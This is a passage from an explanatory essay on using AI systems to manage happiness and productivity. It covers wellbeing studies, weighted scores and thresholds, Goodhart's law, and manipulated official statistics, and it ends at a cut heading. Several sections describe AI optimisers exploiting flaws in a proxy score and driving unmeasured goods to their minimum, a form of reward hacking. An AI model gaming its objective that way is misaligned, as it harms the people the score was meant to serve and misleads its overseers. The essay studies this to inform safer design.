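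A gain for individual scientists may not be an equal gain for science. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that AI tools increase the impact of the scientists who use them, while science as a whole concentrates on a narrower range of topics. An AI system that rewarded each scientist's output would encourage both effects.

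### Fake typing and wasted tokens

These figures mostly come from people who had little to gain by inflating them. Workers behave differently when they think a number could affect their jobs. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that the American bank Wells Fargo had dismissed more than a dozen employees over allegations that they had faked keyboard activity to look as if they were working. Online shops sell devices called mouse jigglers, which keep a cursor moving while the user is away.

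Measures of AI use have gone wrong in a similar way. AI companies count the text their models process in tokens, each about four characters long. An employee at Meta built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, which ranked more than 85,000 colleagues by the tokens they used. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that the leaderboard gave top users titles such as "Token Legend". A second Fortune (2026) article reported in May that total use exceeded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. That is about 700 million tokens per person.

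Gergely reports in *The Pulse* that developers at Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce were deliberately wasting tokens to reach targets for AI use. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Meta and Amazon had soon scrapped their internal tracking because employees were giving AI useless tasks. An Amazon executive, Dave Treadwell, reportedly told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." Uber spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months.

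Tokens are a cost, like the bakery's flour, so using more of them for the same result makes a company less productive. The leaderboards may still have helped at first by giving people a reason to try unfamiliar tools.

Amazon told employees that token use would not count in their performance reviews, but several still worried that managers were watching the numbers, and one described "so much pressure" to use the tools. An AI system that only displayed such a ranking could similarly change how people work, even if nobody told it to reward or punish anyone.

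## Combining happiness and productivity in one score

Someone has to decide how much happiness to give up for productivity, or the reverse, because the two don't always rise together. An AI system can't just raise whichever is easier to measure and count on the other to follow. Evidence shows that putting people in a better mood can make them work better, at least in some jobs and for a while. But getting people to produce more doesn't reliably make them happier, and can make them less happy.

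### Do happier people produce more?

Oswald, Proto and Sgroi (2015), in *Happiness and Productivity*, report four experiments in which people did arithmetic for money. The participants were just over 700 students at the University of Warwick, as Sgroi (2015) explains in a briefing of the same title. They had ten minutes to add up as many sets of five two-digit numbers as they could. In three of the experiments, the researchers first cheered up a randomly chosen group:

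- Comedy. Among 276 students, those who had watched ten minutes of comedy sketches got over 10% more sums right than the others.
- Comedy, with repeated questions about mood. The clip raised happiness by about one point on a seven-point scale. Among these 104 students, a bigger rise in happiness went with a bigger gain in correct answers.
- Snacks. Half of 148 students got chocolate, fruit and drinks, which cost about $2 a head. They got almost 20% more sums right.

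The students attempted more sums but did not get a larger share of them right, so the gain came from effort. In the fourth experiment, students who reported a recent death or serious illness in the family were less happy and got about two fewer sums right. This is weaker evidence, because grief can distract people as well as lower their mood.

Oswald and colleagues estimated the overall productivity gain at about 12%. But the students watched the comedy clip for ten minutes and then did sums for only ten minutes. A 12% gain would have to last about 83 minutes to make up for the time spent watching.

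In *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?*, Bellet, De Neve and Ward (2022) followed 1,793 people who sold phone, broadband and television contracts at 11 call centres run by the British company BT. Every Thursday for six months, these workers received an email survey about how happy they had felt that week.

Comparing happy weeks with unhappy ones can't show what caused what, since good sales may cheer people up and a rush of calls may wear them out. Bellet and colleagues therefore used the weather. Fog, rain and snow lowered people's mood, but mainly in buildings with a lot of windows. Customers rang from all over the country, so gloomy weather outside one call centre should not have affected the people calling it. The calculation has three steps:

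1. A typical increase in exposure to gloomy weather (one standard deviation) lowered happiness by about 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10.
2. The same increase lowered sales by about 2.5%.
3. If the weather affected sales only through mood, one full point of happiness is worth about 12%, or 3.36 extra sales on top of the usual 25 a week.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.73 to 5.99 extra sales, so the true effect could be as small as 3% or as large as 24%. The weather also changed happiness by only a fraction of a point, so the estimate for a full point is an extrapolation.

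Happier workers sold more mainly because they turned more of their calls into sales. The effect was close to 20% for complex sales such as renegotiating a contract, according to the Wellbeing Research Centre's *How we feel matters at work* (2023). Bellet and colleagues found almost no effect for routine orders. Customers were slightly less satisfied in weeks when the seller was happier, though the data are too noisy to rule out chance. If that result is real, some of the extra sales may have come from persuading people to buy things that didn't suit them.

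Jan-Emmanuel De Neve seems to go too far in telling the Wellbeing Research Centre, which he directs, that "both the moral and business cases are now settled". Bellet and colleagues themselves describe an American study by Decio Coviello and others in which call-centre workers in a better mood answered fewer calls per hour and spent more of their time not working. Most of those workers handled customer service rather than sales. A good mood may help workers persuade customers but do little to help them get through a queue of calls.

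In an earlier version of the BT paper, Bellet, De Neve and Ward (2020) also found that when a worker answered twice as many calls in one week as in another, their happiness was nearly 0.2 points lower in the busier week, on a scale from 1 to 5. An AI manager could therefore raise sales by cheering people up or by sending them more calls, but sending more calls would probably make them less happy. Both studies measured mood over minutes or a week, not satisfaction with life.

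### What AI does to people's working lives

Better tools can raise output without making people work faster, and AI is now the most important example. Recent studies disagree about whether AI makes work more pleasant. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba. About 71% of the staff who answered a survey agreed that AI suggestions made them more motivated, and 66% agreed that the suggestions made their work easier. But the survey asked whether they agreed with statements that favoured AI, and such wording tends to produce agreement.

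Software developers were less enthusiastic. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), nearly half disagreed that AI makes their work more fulfilling, and on average they were neutral about its effect on their motivation. They liked it for repetitive tasks, such as writing routine tests. Developers may enjoy more of the work that AI takes over than customer service staff do.

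*Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025) reports that 22 developers found assigned tasks less demanding with an AI assistant than without one. In their everyday work, however, they rated the tasks they did with AI as more mentally demanding than the tasks they did without it. They may have saved AI for the hardest problems, so the difference in ratings doesn't show that AI made the work more demanding.

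*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found no relationship between how much time people said AI saved them and how much their output changed, and concluded that they took part of the gain as leisure. If someone finishes a report an hour early and spends the hour resting at her desk, her day improves, but her labour productivity doesn't change because her output and recorded hours stay the same. An AI manager that maximised output per hour would try to fill that hour with more work.

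In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, the economist Stevenson expects something similar in offices generally. When washing machines and vacuum cleaners arrived, people began to expect cleaner homes and more elaborate meals, and American mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework in 1965. She thinks AI will bring more work, at a faster pace and to a higher standard, before it reliably frees any time. She argues from history rather than measurement, but her view fits the extra meetings and checking that Anthropic's employees report.

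### When work is no longer needed

Stevenson also asks what would happen to people's lives if AI could do nearly all the work. She is more hopeful about income, because life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, both within countries and between them, and she sees no clear level at which it stops. If everyone shared the gains from AI, average satisfaction could rise a lot, but that sharing could take a long time. In Britain between 1760 and 1840, output per head grew while most workers' wages hardly rose, and many people lived their whole working lives without seeing the benefit.

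A sense of purpose depends much less on income. Across 132 countries, people in poorer nations were more likely to say their lives had an important purpose or meaning, and the difference disappeared once researchers took religion into account. In 2024 the Japanese government began asking people about *ikigai*, or what makes life worth living. Richer people reported somewhat more of it, but volunteering and community life mattered much more.

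Past cases are only partly comparable to a society without jobs. People on low incomes tend to report more purpose after they retire. But many American housewives in the 1950s and 1960s felt their days had become empty as machines took over the hard work, a feeling the writer Betty Friedan called "the problem that has no name". Unemployment today is also a poor comparison, because people who lose their jobs lose pay and status while their neighbours keep both.

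Stevenson concludes that people could do well without jobs if they share the income and gain respect in other roles, such as parent, carer or volunteer. A score that combines life satisfaction and productivity could miss a failure to gain that respect, because higher incomes might keep satisfaction up while people's sense of purpose declined. The system would therefore also need something like the ONS question about purpose.

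### The weight decides the policy

Since happiness and productivity can move in opposite directions, a system that pursues both needs a rule for combining them. A simple one is:

score = S + k × ln(P)

S is average life satisfaction from 0 to 10, P is labour productivity, ln is the natural logarithm, and k is the weight on productivity. Because of the logarithm, a 10% rise in productivity counts the same whatever the starting level, and measuring output in dollars instead of pounds doesn't change how the policies rank.

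Suppose a faster pace of work raises output per hour by 10% and lowers life satisfaction by 0.3 points. The score then changes by:

−0.3 + k × ln(1.10) = −0.3 + 0.0953k

This is positive only if k is more than about 3.15. The table compares the faster pace with a gentler one that lowers output per hour by 5% and raises satisfaction by 0.2 points:

| Weight (k) | Change in score from the faster pace | Change in score from the gentler pace |
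|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | +0.15 |
| 3.5 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| 5 | +0.18 | −0.06 |

The effects on workers are the same in every row. A system with a weight of 1 would slow the work down, and one with a weight of 5 would speed it up.

Earlier figures give a rough idea of what a reasonable weight might be. Unemployment goes with a 0.7-point drop, and Kaiser and Lepinteur put the ratio of unemployment to log income between 2 and 5, though this estimate is fragile. Dividing the drop by that ratio makes one unit of log income worth between 0.14 and 0.35 points. To approve the faster pace, somebody would have to value productivity at least nine times as highly as that.

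Even a weight of 0.35 might be too high. If higher productivity raises people's pay and the pay makes them more satisfied, S already includes the benefit, and the productivity term counts it again. A separate term makes sense only for benefits that don't show up in people's satisfaction now, such as tax revenue for a hospital that will treat patients in twenty years.

### Minimum thresholds

A weighted sum also puts no limit on how much of one thing the system may trade for the other. In the factory where machines replace 900 of 1,000 workers, labour productivity rises tenfold. If each of the 900 loses 0.7 points of life satisfaction, the average across all 1,000 falls by 0.63. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so the dismissals raise the score whenever k is above about 0.27.

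With a weight of 1, which seemed cautious when the choice was about the pace of work, the dismissals would therefore pass easily. At a weight of 3.15, a tenfold rise in productivity would make up for a fall of 7.25 points in everyone's life satisfaction, which is nearly the whole British average of about 7.5.

Multiplying the terms instead of adding them offers some protection against a high score on one hiding a low score on the other. If a system rates happiness and output from 0 to 10, scores of 9 and 1 have an ordinary average of 5, the same as two scores of 5. The geometric mean of 9 and 1, the square root of 9 × 1, is only 3. But the system can still trade happiness against output. A rise in output from 5 to 6.25 cancels out a fall in happiness from 5 to 4.

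A minimum threshold sets a firmer limit. Suppose no policy may take any group's average satisfaction below 7. If the factory's workers started at 7.5, the 900 would drop to 6.8, and the rule would block the dismissals whatever the value of k. The rule has to cover groups as well as the whole workforce, because if 100 of the 1,000 workers fell from 7.5 to 4.5, the overall average would still be 7.2, which is above the threshold.

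Thresholds bring their own difficulties:

- Somebody has to choose the level, which is as much a value judgement as choosing k.
- Some people are already below any sensible level, so the system would also need a rule about helping them, or at least about not making things worse.
- Random error in individual answers makes thresholds more useful for groups than for single people.
- The system could still push everyone down to just above the line if the gain in output was large enough.

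A threshold limits the damage a bad weight can do, but the system still needs a weight for every choice above the threshold.

### The United Nations dashboard

Governments have the same problem, but with more than two measures to combine. In 2025 the UN Secretary-General asked a group of experts to recommend a limited set of indicators that go beyond GDP. Their report, *Counting What Counts* (UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, May 2026), proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators. These include life satisfaction, loneliness, healthy life expectancy, murder rates, air pollution and time spent on unpaid care, but not labour productivity.

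The group presents the case for a single number fairly. It agrees with Burger and colleagues that a dashboard with mixed results doesn't settle whether a country is better off. GDP owes much of its influence to being one figure that people can easily compare across countries and years. The designers of a combined index also have to state how much each part counts, so other people can see and dispute their choice.

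A dashboard, on the other hand, shows where a country is doing badly and so where it needs to act. There is also no agreed way to combine the indicators, and different assumptions can lead to very different results. After long discussions, the experts "did not reach consensus" on a headline index. They recommended developing a small number of headline indices to publish alongside the dashboard, and described two options. Both adjust household income for inequality, and one also lowers the figure where health, the environment or other aspects of life fall short of a benchmark. Burger and colleagues instead propose making life satisfaction the headline measure.

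The UN High-Level Expert Group also compares ways of choosing the weights:

- Statistical patterns. A computer can derive weights from how the indicators vary together, but this hides the value judgements instead of removing them.
- Equal weights. The Human Development Index uses these. They are easy to explain but essentially arbitrary.
- Deliberation. Experts or the public can discuss priorities openly, although the result depends on who takes part and how the organisers put the questions.
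- People's own preferences. Researchers can ask people what they would trade, observe their choices, or estimate how strongly each indicator is related to life satisfaction.

The last of these methods produced the rough estimate of 0.14 to 0.35 for k. Its advantage is that it starts from people's own lives. But an index that weights everything by its link with life satisfaction largely predicts life satisfaction, so it gives little weight to anything that matters for other reasons. The labourer who has learned to expect little would score well on it if poor schooling no longer affected how he rates his life.

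### Return on Flourishing

One recent proposal combines a score with thresholds and applies both to AI. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, define flourishing as a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good, including the surroundings they live in. They divide it into physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing. Planetary wellbeing covers the health of the natural world. Total flourishing, F, is a weighted sum of the six, with weights that add up to 1. Return on Flourishing is then:

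RoF = change in F ÷ resources invested

The change means the difference from what would have happened otherwise. Ruan and colleagues add that a positive return isn't enough by itself. A company should normally introduce or expand an AI system only if it meets five conditions:

1. The overall return is positive.
2. No important dimension falls below a threshold set in advance.
3. No group that the system substantially affects suffers an unacceptable loss.
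4. The result holds up under other reasonable weights, measures and time periods.
5. No feasible alternative does better.

One example is an imaginary service company that brings AI into about 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15%, errors fall by 12% and the investment makes money. But the workers have less autonomy, financial security and contact with colleagues, and they find less meaning in their work. This might count as a success in an ordinary business case. Under Return on Flourishing, the company would have to change the plan, for example by guaranteeing retraining or new posts, letting workers help redesign their jobs, or sharing the gains through better pay. It would then measure the results again before going further.

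The fourth condition deals well with the problem of choosing k. The faster pace of work passes with a weight of 3.5 and fails with a weight of 3, so a company couldn't approve it just by choosing 3.5. It would have to show that every reasonable weight is above 3.15. Ruan and colleagues also say that the company using the AI should not be the only one to set the weights and thresholds.

The formula is a ratio, so it doesn't show how much good a scheme does in total. Suppose a £1,000 scheme adds 1 unit of flourishing and a £1 million scheme adds 500. The cheaper scheme has twice the return, but the other does 500 times as much good. Ranking by return works only if the money saved by choosing the cheaper scheme can buy more flourishing at a similar rate.

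Ruan and colleagues also suggest building flourishing into an AI system's objective as R = αΠ + βF, where Π is profit, output or something similar, F is flourishing, and α and β are weights. This fits poorly with the five conditions. Without them, the formula is another plain weighted sum, and enough profit could make up for any loss of flourishing. The sum inside F has the same flaw, since a large financial gain could hide the collapse of people's relationships.

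Ruan and colleagues acknowledge these limits and present their proposal "not as a ready-made universal reward function" but as an aid to human decisions. They say that maximising the score must not override people's rights. They have not estimated the weights from data or tested the method in a field trial. They want companies to try it first in pilots that compare departments already using AI with departments that will start later, and to report each dimension as well as the total.

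## Why a measure fails when it becomes a target

A score with sensible weights and thresholds can still stop working once a system tries to raise it. Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a pattern in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He was writing about monetary policy, where the quantity of money stopped being a useful guide once governments made it an official target.

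The law doesn't explain why the pattern collapses or how much damage follows. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms, each of which could affect a measure of wellbeing:

- Regressional. Every score contains some error, so choosing the highest score also means choosing a lucky error. If a city tries 200 wellbeing schemes and expands the one with the largest measured gain, part of that gain was probably chance.
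- Extremal. A link that holds in ordinary conditions can break in extreme ones. Suppose people who see friends five times a week are more satisfied than people who never do. A system that arranged forty meetings a week for everyone would be relying on a pattern that nobody has observed at that level.
- Causal. Two things can go together without one causing the other. Healthy people tend to be more satisfied and also find it easier to volunteer, so a city might use volunteering as a proxy for wellbeing. If it then made volunteering a condition of getting a council flat, volunteering would rise and nobody would be any healthier.
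- Adversarial. People change their behaviour when they know what the measure is. If grants go to the districts with the lowest life satisfaction, a local politician has a reason to ask residents to give low answers.

Manheim and Garrabrant compare some adversarial cases to a story about colonial India that may not be true. In it, the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill, and the number of cobras increased.

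Several mechanisms can operate at once, but some give less warning than others. Regressional error is always present and fairly predictable. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares extremal error to predicting outside the range of the data. Extremal error is harder to anticipate because the system's behaviour can change sharply as the system becomes more powerful. A cautious pilot scheme could therefore go well and provide no evidence of what a stronger system would do with the same score.

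An instrument can also stop working beyond a certain range. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. The life satisfaction scale has a similar limit, because someone who already answers 10 cannot report that life has got better.

### How much of a high score is luck

Suppose an AI system scores policies by their estimated effect on wellbeing:

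score = true benefit + error

Benefit and error are both differences from the average policy, so 0 is average. They are independent of each other, and each follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The expected benefit of a policy is then:

expected benefit = score × variance of benefit ÷ (variance of benefit + variance of error)

If benefit and error have equal variances, a policy that scores 4 has an expected benefit of 4 × 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 2. Each is equally likely to have contributed more to the score, so the best guess is that each contributed half.

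Choosing the policy with the highest score is still sensible here, since a policy that scores 6 should deliver 3 units of benefit and one that scores 4 should deliver 2. But it is a mistake to treat the score as the expected benefit. If the policy that scores 4 uses resources worth 3 units of benefit, it looks worthwhile but will lose 1 unit on average.

The ranking can also go wrong if the system measures some policies more accurately than others. Suppose a large trial gives policy A a score of 3, with an error variance one ninth of the variance in benefit. Its expected benefit is 3 × 0.9 = 2.7. A small trial gives policy B a score of 4, with an error variance equal to the variance in benefit, so its expected benefit is 4 × 0.5 = 2. A system that compared the raw scores would choose B. Over many such decisions, it would tend to favour the policies it had measured least accurately.

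When errors are normally distributed, the damage stays limited however hard the system searches. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*) found that if the errors are independent of the benefit, the correlation between score and benefit among the top options falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*) extended the result to errors related to the benefit. They call this case "benign" because the expected benefit keeps rising with the score, as long as benefits vary more than errors.

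The correlation can vanish while the benefit keeps growing. Similarly, an entrance exam can pick out ten very able students from thousands of applicants, even though the small differences between their marks are a poor guide to which of the ten is most able.

### When the errors can be huge

Normally distributed errors are fairly harmless because very large ones almost never occur. Extreme values are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution. Suppose the true benefits of policies follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score is exactly right for 999 policies in every 1,000. The remaining policy exploits a flaw in the measure that adds between 10 and 1,000 points to its score, with every amount equally likely.

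- A system that compares 100 policies will find no flaw about nine times in ten. It will then choose the best policy, with a benefit of about 2.5.
- A system that compares 10,000 policies will find about ten flaws. It will choose the policy whose flaw adds the most, with a score of around 900. The average benefit will be close to 0, no better than a random choice.

The more powerful search produces a score hundreds of times higher but does less good. If the policies that exploit flaws in the measure also tend to hurt people, the more powerful search will do harm.

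Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, review the mathematical results on this problem. The effect of further optimisation depends mostly on whether benefits or errors have the heavier tail. If benefits do, an extremely high score probably comes from an extremely good policy, and further optimisation stays useful. As the tail of the errors gets heavier, further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful.

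El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked through several cases in which the true benefit is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. When the errors follow an exponential distribution, whose tail is somewhat heavier than a bell curve's, the benefit rises with the score and then levels off. When they follow a power law, which has a much heavier tail, the benefit rises and then falls back to what a random choice would give.

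In another version, a policy can do unlimited harm, and the largest measurement errors occur with the worst policies. The expected benefit then falls without limit as the system selects policies with higher scores. This can happen even when the errors average zero at every level of benefit, so a check for average bias would not detect the problem.

For errors with heavy tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough rule for how selective a choice can safely be. If score and benefit have a correlation of 0.9, choosing from anything narrower than the top 49% of options can backfire. Choosing safely from the top 1% requires a correlation of about 0.99995. Nobody knows how closely average life satisfaction tracks the true benefits of policies.

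El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a simple recommender system whose user gradually came to prefer whatever the system showed. The test used to choose the system's settings underestimated how strongly past content changed the user's taste. Across 100,000 settings, the test score and the user's simulated satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. But the setting with the best test score, 61,099, produced a satisfaction score of only 986, when another setting would have produced 56,539. The simulation shows that a proxy can track the true goal well on average and still fail badly at its highest scores, though a toy model can't show how often this happens in practice.

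Maier and colleagues conclude that the harmful case is a plausible default for powerful general-purpose AI, so developers should limit how hard they optimise. The theorems alone don't establish this. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions. Nobody can check which case applies without already knowing the true benefits. The errors in an average on a scale from 0 to 10 are also limited.

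Life satisfaction is still a particular worry because real policies tend to move the average by small amounts, while a method that changed people's answers directly could add several points. Even losing a job goes with a drop of only 0.7 points. Errors can dominate the search without being infinite, as long as they can be much larger than any real gain from a policy.

### What happens to the things a score leaves out

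A score can also fail without any random error, because it leaves out something that people value. Suppose a town has ten units of staff time to split between helping people find work and running places where they can meet. Welfare is the sum of the square roots of the two amounts, so the first units of each do the most good. The town's AI system has a score that counts only the help with work, and it starts from 2 units:

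| Help with work | Meeting places | System's score | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

At first the system makes people better off, so an official who checked after the first step would see an improvement. But the score keeps rising after welfare has peaked. Moving the final unit does the most damage, lowering welfare by 0.84 while raising the score by 0.16.

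Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. If the system's optimisation settles at a final state, everything people value that the score omits will be at its lowest possible level. If any omitted good were above that level, the system could still raise its score by giving up some of that good for more of something the score counts, so it would not have settled.

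The damage depends on how low the omitted good can fall. In the town, it can't fall below zero, and welfare never falls below 3.16. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss can exceed any limit if the omitted good can fall far enough and if pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

They illustrate this with a content recommender. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, but rewards the system only for the first two, which are easier to measure. The total value rises, levels off and then falls quickly. Rewarding any other two of the four also eventually leads to a loss.

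In the model, people's goods compete for limited resources, but that isn't always true in practice. Better health may bring more friendships, so a system could raise both. But the easy joint gains eventually run out, and a more powerful system then has to take from one good to add to another.

Supporters of life satisfaction scores can reply that the question leaves nothing out, because people rating their lives as a whole can take account of their work, friends, health and anything else they care about. If people did this fully, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result would not apply to the score, but the problem of error would remain.

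### Frey and Gallus against a happiness target

Adversarial failure could undermine even a complete and accurate happiness question. The social scientist Donald Campbell warned that an indicator attracts more corruption as officials rely on it more for their decisions. In 2013 the economists Bruno Frey and Jana Gallus applied a similar idea to national happiness. Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, argue roughly as follows:

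1. As long as happiness isn't an official goal, most people answer surveys honestly, and random influences such as the weather cancel out.
2. Once a government makes a national happiness index its main goal, voters and the media will judge it by that index.
3. Citizens then have a reason to misreport their happiness. Opponents of the government can punish it with low answers, and supporters can reward it with high ones.
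4. Politicians also have a reason to raise the index, and they can do so without making anyone happier.
5. The index therefore stops being a reliable guide to how happy people are.

Premise 1 is reasonable, given the evidence that the answers carry information. The situation in Premise 2 has hardly arisen. Britain has published wellbeing figures for years, but they don't decide its elections.

Premise 3 is plausible, but its effect is hard to quantify. People might lie even though one answer barely moves a national average, just as they vote when a single vote is very unlikely to matter. They also risk nothing by lying, because nobody can check their answers. The effect could be large enough to matter. If one person in ten took two points off their answer to punish the government, the average would fall by 0.2, as much as British life satisfaction fell between early 2019 and early 2026. Supporters'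 exaggerations would cancel some of this, and Frey and Gallus accept that nobody can predict which way the index would move.

Premise 4 gets more detail in a companion article. Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Political economy of happiness*, sort a government's options into three groups:

- Desirable. It could reduce unemployment and inflation, improve education or stop subsidising long commutes.
- Dubious. It could run the survey in spring or on Valentine's Day, leave out prisoners, or chase up only those missing respondents who live in prosperous areas. It could discard very low answers as insincere, or switch to another index with better results. In the extreme case, it could hand out a happiness pill.
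- Illegitimate. It could delete unhappy answers and invent happy ones.

Misuse of some of the dubious options would be hard to prove, because a statistician may have good reasons to change the season of a survey or to remove careless answers.

But a government with a motive and an opportunity to cheat may not cheat, or may not cheat by much. Frey and Gallus acknowledge that there is little research on how much governments manipulate their figures. Their examples come from economic statistics, such as understated budget deficits in Greece and Italy. Premise 5 therefore depends on how governments behave when a number matters to them.

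### Night lights and supermarket prices

GDP is a useful test because every government would like to report strong growth. The economist Luis Martinez compared the official growth of 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 with their brightness at night, which satellites record and governments can't easily fake. The same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates*. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate their growth by about 35%, so an autocracy that grew by 2% would report 2.7%.

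The gap remained after Martinez allowed for many ways in which autocracies' economies might differ that could affect how much light goes with a given amount of growth. In an earlier version of the study, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates*, Martinez (2017) also found that the gap was larger in years of low growth and before elections. A difference in economic structure would not normally vary with the timing of elections.

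The overstatement was concentrated in public investment and government spending, which outsiders can't easily check. Martinez explains in the Harris School of Public Policy's *Q&A* that autocracies avoided inflating their trade figures, which their trading partners also record. A happiness index could be inflated in the same way as the spending figures, because outsiders can't check people's answers either.

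Martinez's results only partly support Frey and Gallus, whose argument is about democracies. Martinez used democracies as the honest standard of comparison, so the study can't detect exaggeration that is equally common everywhere. It does suggest that a free press, courts and opposition parties limit how much a government can exaggerate.

Argentina shows that a democracy can still produce badly misleading figures. Its government intervened in the national statistics institute in January 2007, after inflation had become a sensitive political issue. Cavallo (2013), in *Online and official price indexes*, used software to collect prices every day from the websites of large supermarkets in five Latin American countries between October 2007 and March 2011. He compared them with the official figures for the same kinds of goods:

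| Country | Annual inflation online | Official annual inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | 3.00% | 3.19% |
| Venezuela | 27.43% | 29.38% |
| Argentina | 20.14% | 8.38% |

Online prices also matched the official average in Brazil and Colombia, so the method itself doesn't seem to exaggerate inflation. A second Argentine supermarket with richer customers gave similar results to the first.

The false figure distorted other statistics. The official poverty rate in early 2011 was 9.9%, but with Cavallo's prices it would have been 25.9%. If prices in the whole economy had risen as fast as those online, annual economic growth would have been about 0.5% instead of the official 10%. An AI system that used official data to decide who needed help would have missed a large share of the poor, even if nobody had tampered with the system.

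Argentina's official inflation figures rose and fell at about the same times as those based on online prices, so anyone who knew to multiply them by roughly three could still have learned something from them. A manipulated happiness index might likewise show which years were worse while misrepresenting how well people were doing. Frey and Gallus go too far if they mean that such an index would contain no information.

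### Dubai's Happiness Meter

Dubai made a happiness score an official target. Its Happiness Meter, launched by the government in 2015, lets people rate their experience at service centres, on websites and in apps. The UAE Government's *Happiness in Dubai Government* describes the meter as a measurement of the happiness goal in the city's development plan for 2021. Smart Dubai (2019), which ran the meter, announced that it wanted to raise happiness levels to 95% by 2021.

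Smart Dubai's *Happiness Meter* reports a score of 90% in 2018 and 96% in 2023. Services may well have improved, but the score can't show whether people in Dubai became happier with their lives, because a person who is content with a parking permit website may still be lonely or in debt.

In 2017, customer votes made up only 70% of the meter's overall scores, Emirates 24/7 reported. The other 30% came from "interaction via smart channels", which presumably means the use of websites and apps. If so, a department could have raised its happiness score by moving people online, even if they preferred to talk to someone at a counter.

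The meter gives public bodies an incentive to improve their rankings, according to ITU's *Case study*, a report from the UN telecommunications agency. Zawya (2017) reported that businesses had to use the meter to win an annual service award. This competition can lead to shorter queues and politer staff. It can also lead staff to ask for votes mainly from customers who look pleased, and the published scores would rise either way.

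Dubai's separate index of customer happiness averaged 86% for 2021, according to Dubai Eye 103.8's *H H Sheikh Hamdan reveals happiness scores of Dubai government entities*. That year, officials removed two components from the index, one that relied on "mystery shoppers" and another called "society's opinion". They wanted the index to reflect customers' views more closely, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed approves employee happiness results*. Their reason was sensible, but the change makes earlier and later scores harder to compare. Frey and Gallus predicted that governments would switch to more favourable indices, and an outsider would find it hard to tell such a switch from an honest improvement in method.

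The clearest lesson from Dubai is that "happiness" began as a broad goal for people's lives and came to refer to something narrower. Managers needed a number they could influence, and the one they got measured their own services. None of this proves that anyone gamed the numbers.

### Should wellbeing be the goal of government?

Frey and Gallus want governments to stop trying to maximise happiness. They think this approach treats the government as a benevolent dictator who already knows the right policy, which leaves little room for debate between people with different values. Instead, they want governments to create conditions in which people can pursue happiness in their own way, such as the rule of law, free media, good schools and a say in public decisions.

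The economists Paul Frijters, Andrew Clark, Christian Krekel and Richard Layard defended the opposite view in *A Happy Choice* (2020), arguing that wellbeing should be the goal of government. They trace this idea back to the ancient Greeks and the Enlightenment. They favour measures based on citizens' own evaluations of their lives, because these respect people's role as political agents. This answers the charge of dictatorship fairly well, since each citizen applies their own standard and an official who uses life satisfaction doesn't have to decide whether a good life needs more money or more leisure.

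It is a weaker answer to the problem of gaming, but their side can also point out that happiness isn't the only measure people manipulate. The best evidence of manipulation concerns GDP and inflation, so the risk of it gives governments no reason to go back to steering by GDP. Frey and Gallus would reply that a single happiness index concentrates the temptation in one number, which is easier to distort because it is subjective.

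A government can aim at wellbeing without staking its reputation on a national index. Frijters and colleagues also consider how officials would make everyday decisions with wellbeing in mind. An official using the British Treasury's WELLBYs, for instance, can judge a single befriending scheme from a trial. People in the trial have little reason to flatter or punish the prime minister, but they may still exaggerate if they want the scheme to continue, and the charity that runs it has a reason to present the results well.

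In 2020, Daniel Benjamin, Kristen Cooper, Ori Heffetz and Miles Kimball argued that governments should routinely collect wellbeing data as a valuable complement to traditional economic indicators. But they didn't think the data were ready to compete with those indicators yet. One of their main reasons was that a single question doesn't seem to capture everything people care about.

The evidence comes from studies that ask people to choose between two options, such as a job with better pay and a job with more time to sleep, and to predict which would make them happier or more satisfied. The two answers usually agree. When they differ, people tend to give up some predicted happiness for things such as a sense of purpose, control over their lives or their family's happiness. Some may be making a mistake, but the tendency persists in conditions where mistakes and similar explanations are less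 likely.

Benjamin and colleagues would like to combine several questions into a broader index, weighted to reflect what people choose when they have to trade one thing for another. They regard this as promising but unfinished.

The middle position seems the most reasonable for governments, which can consider a life satisfaction score alongside other evidence and argue about what it means. That position also weakens the claim that life satisfaction leaves nothing out. If people value control over their lives beyond its effect on their answers, then by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's reasoning, an AI system that maximised those answers would sacrifice that control wherever that raised the score.

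## When the system controls what feeds its score

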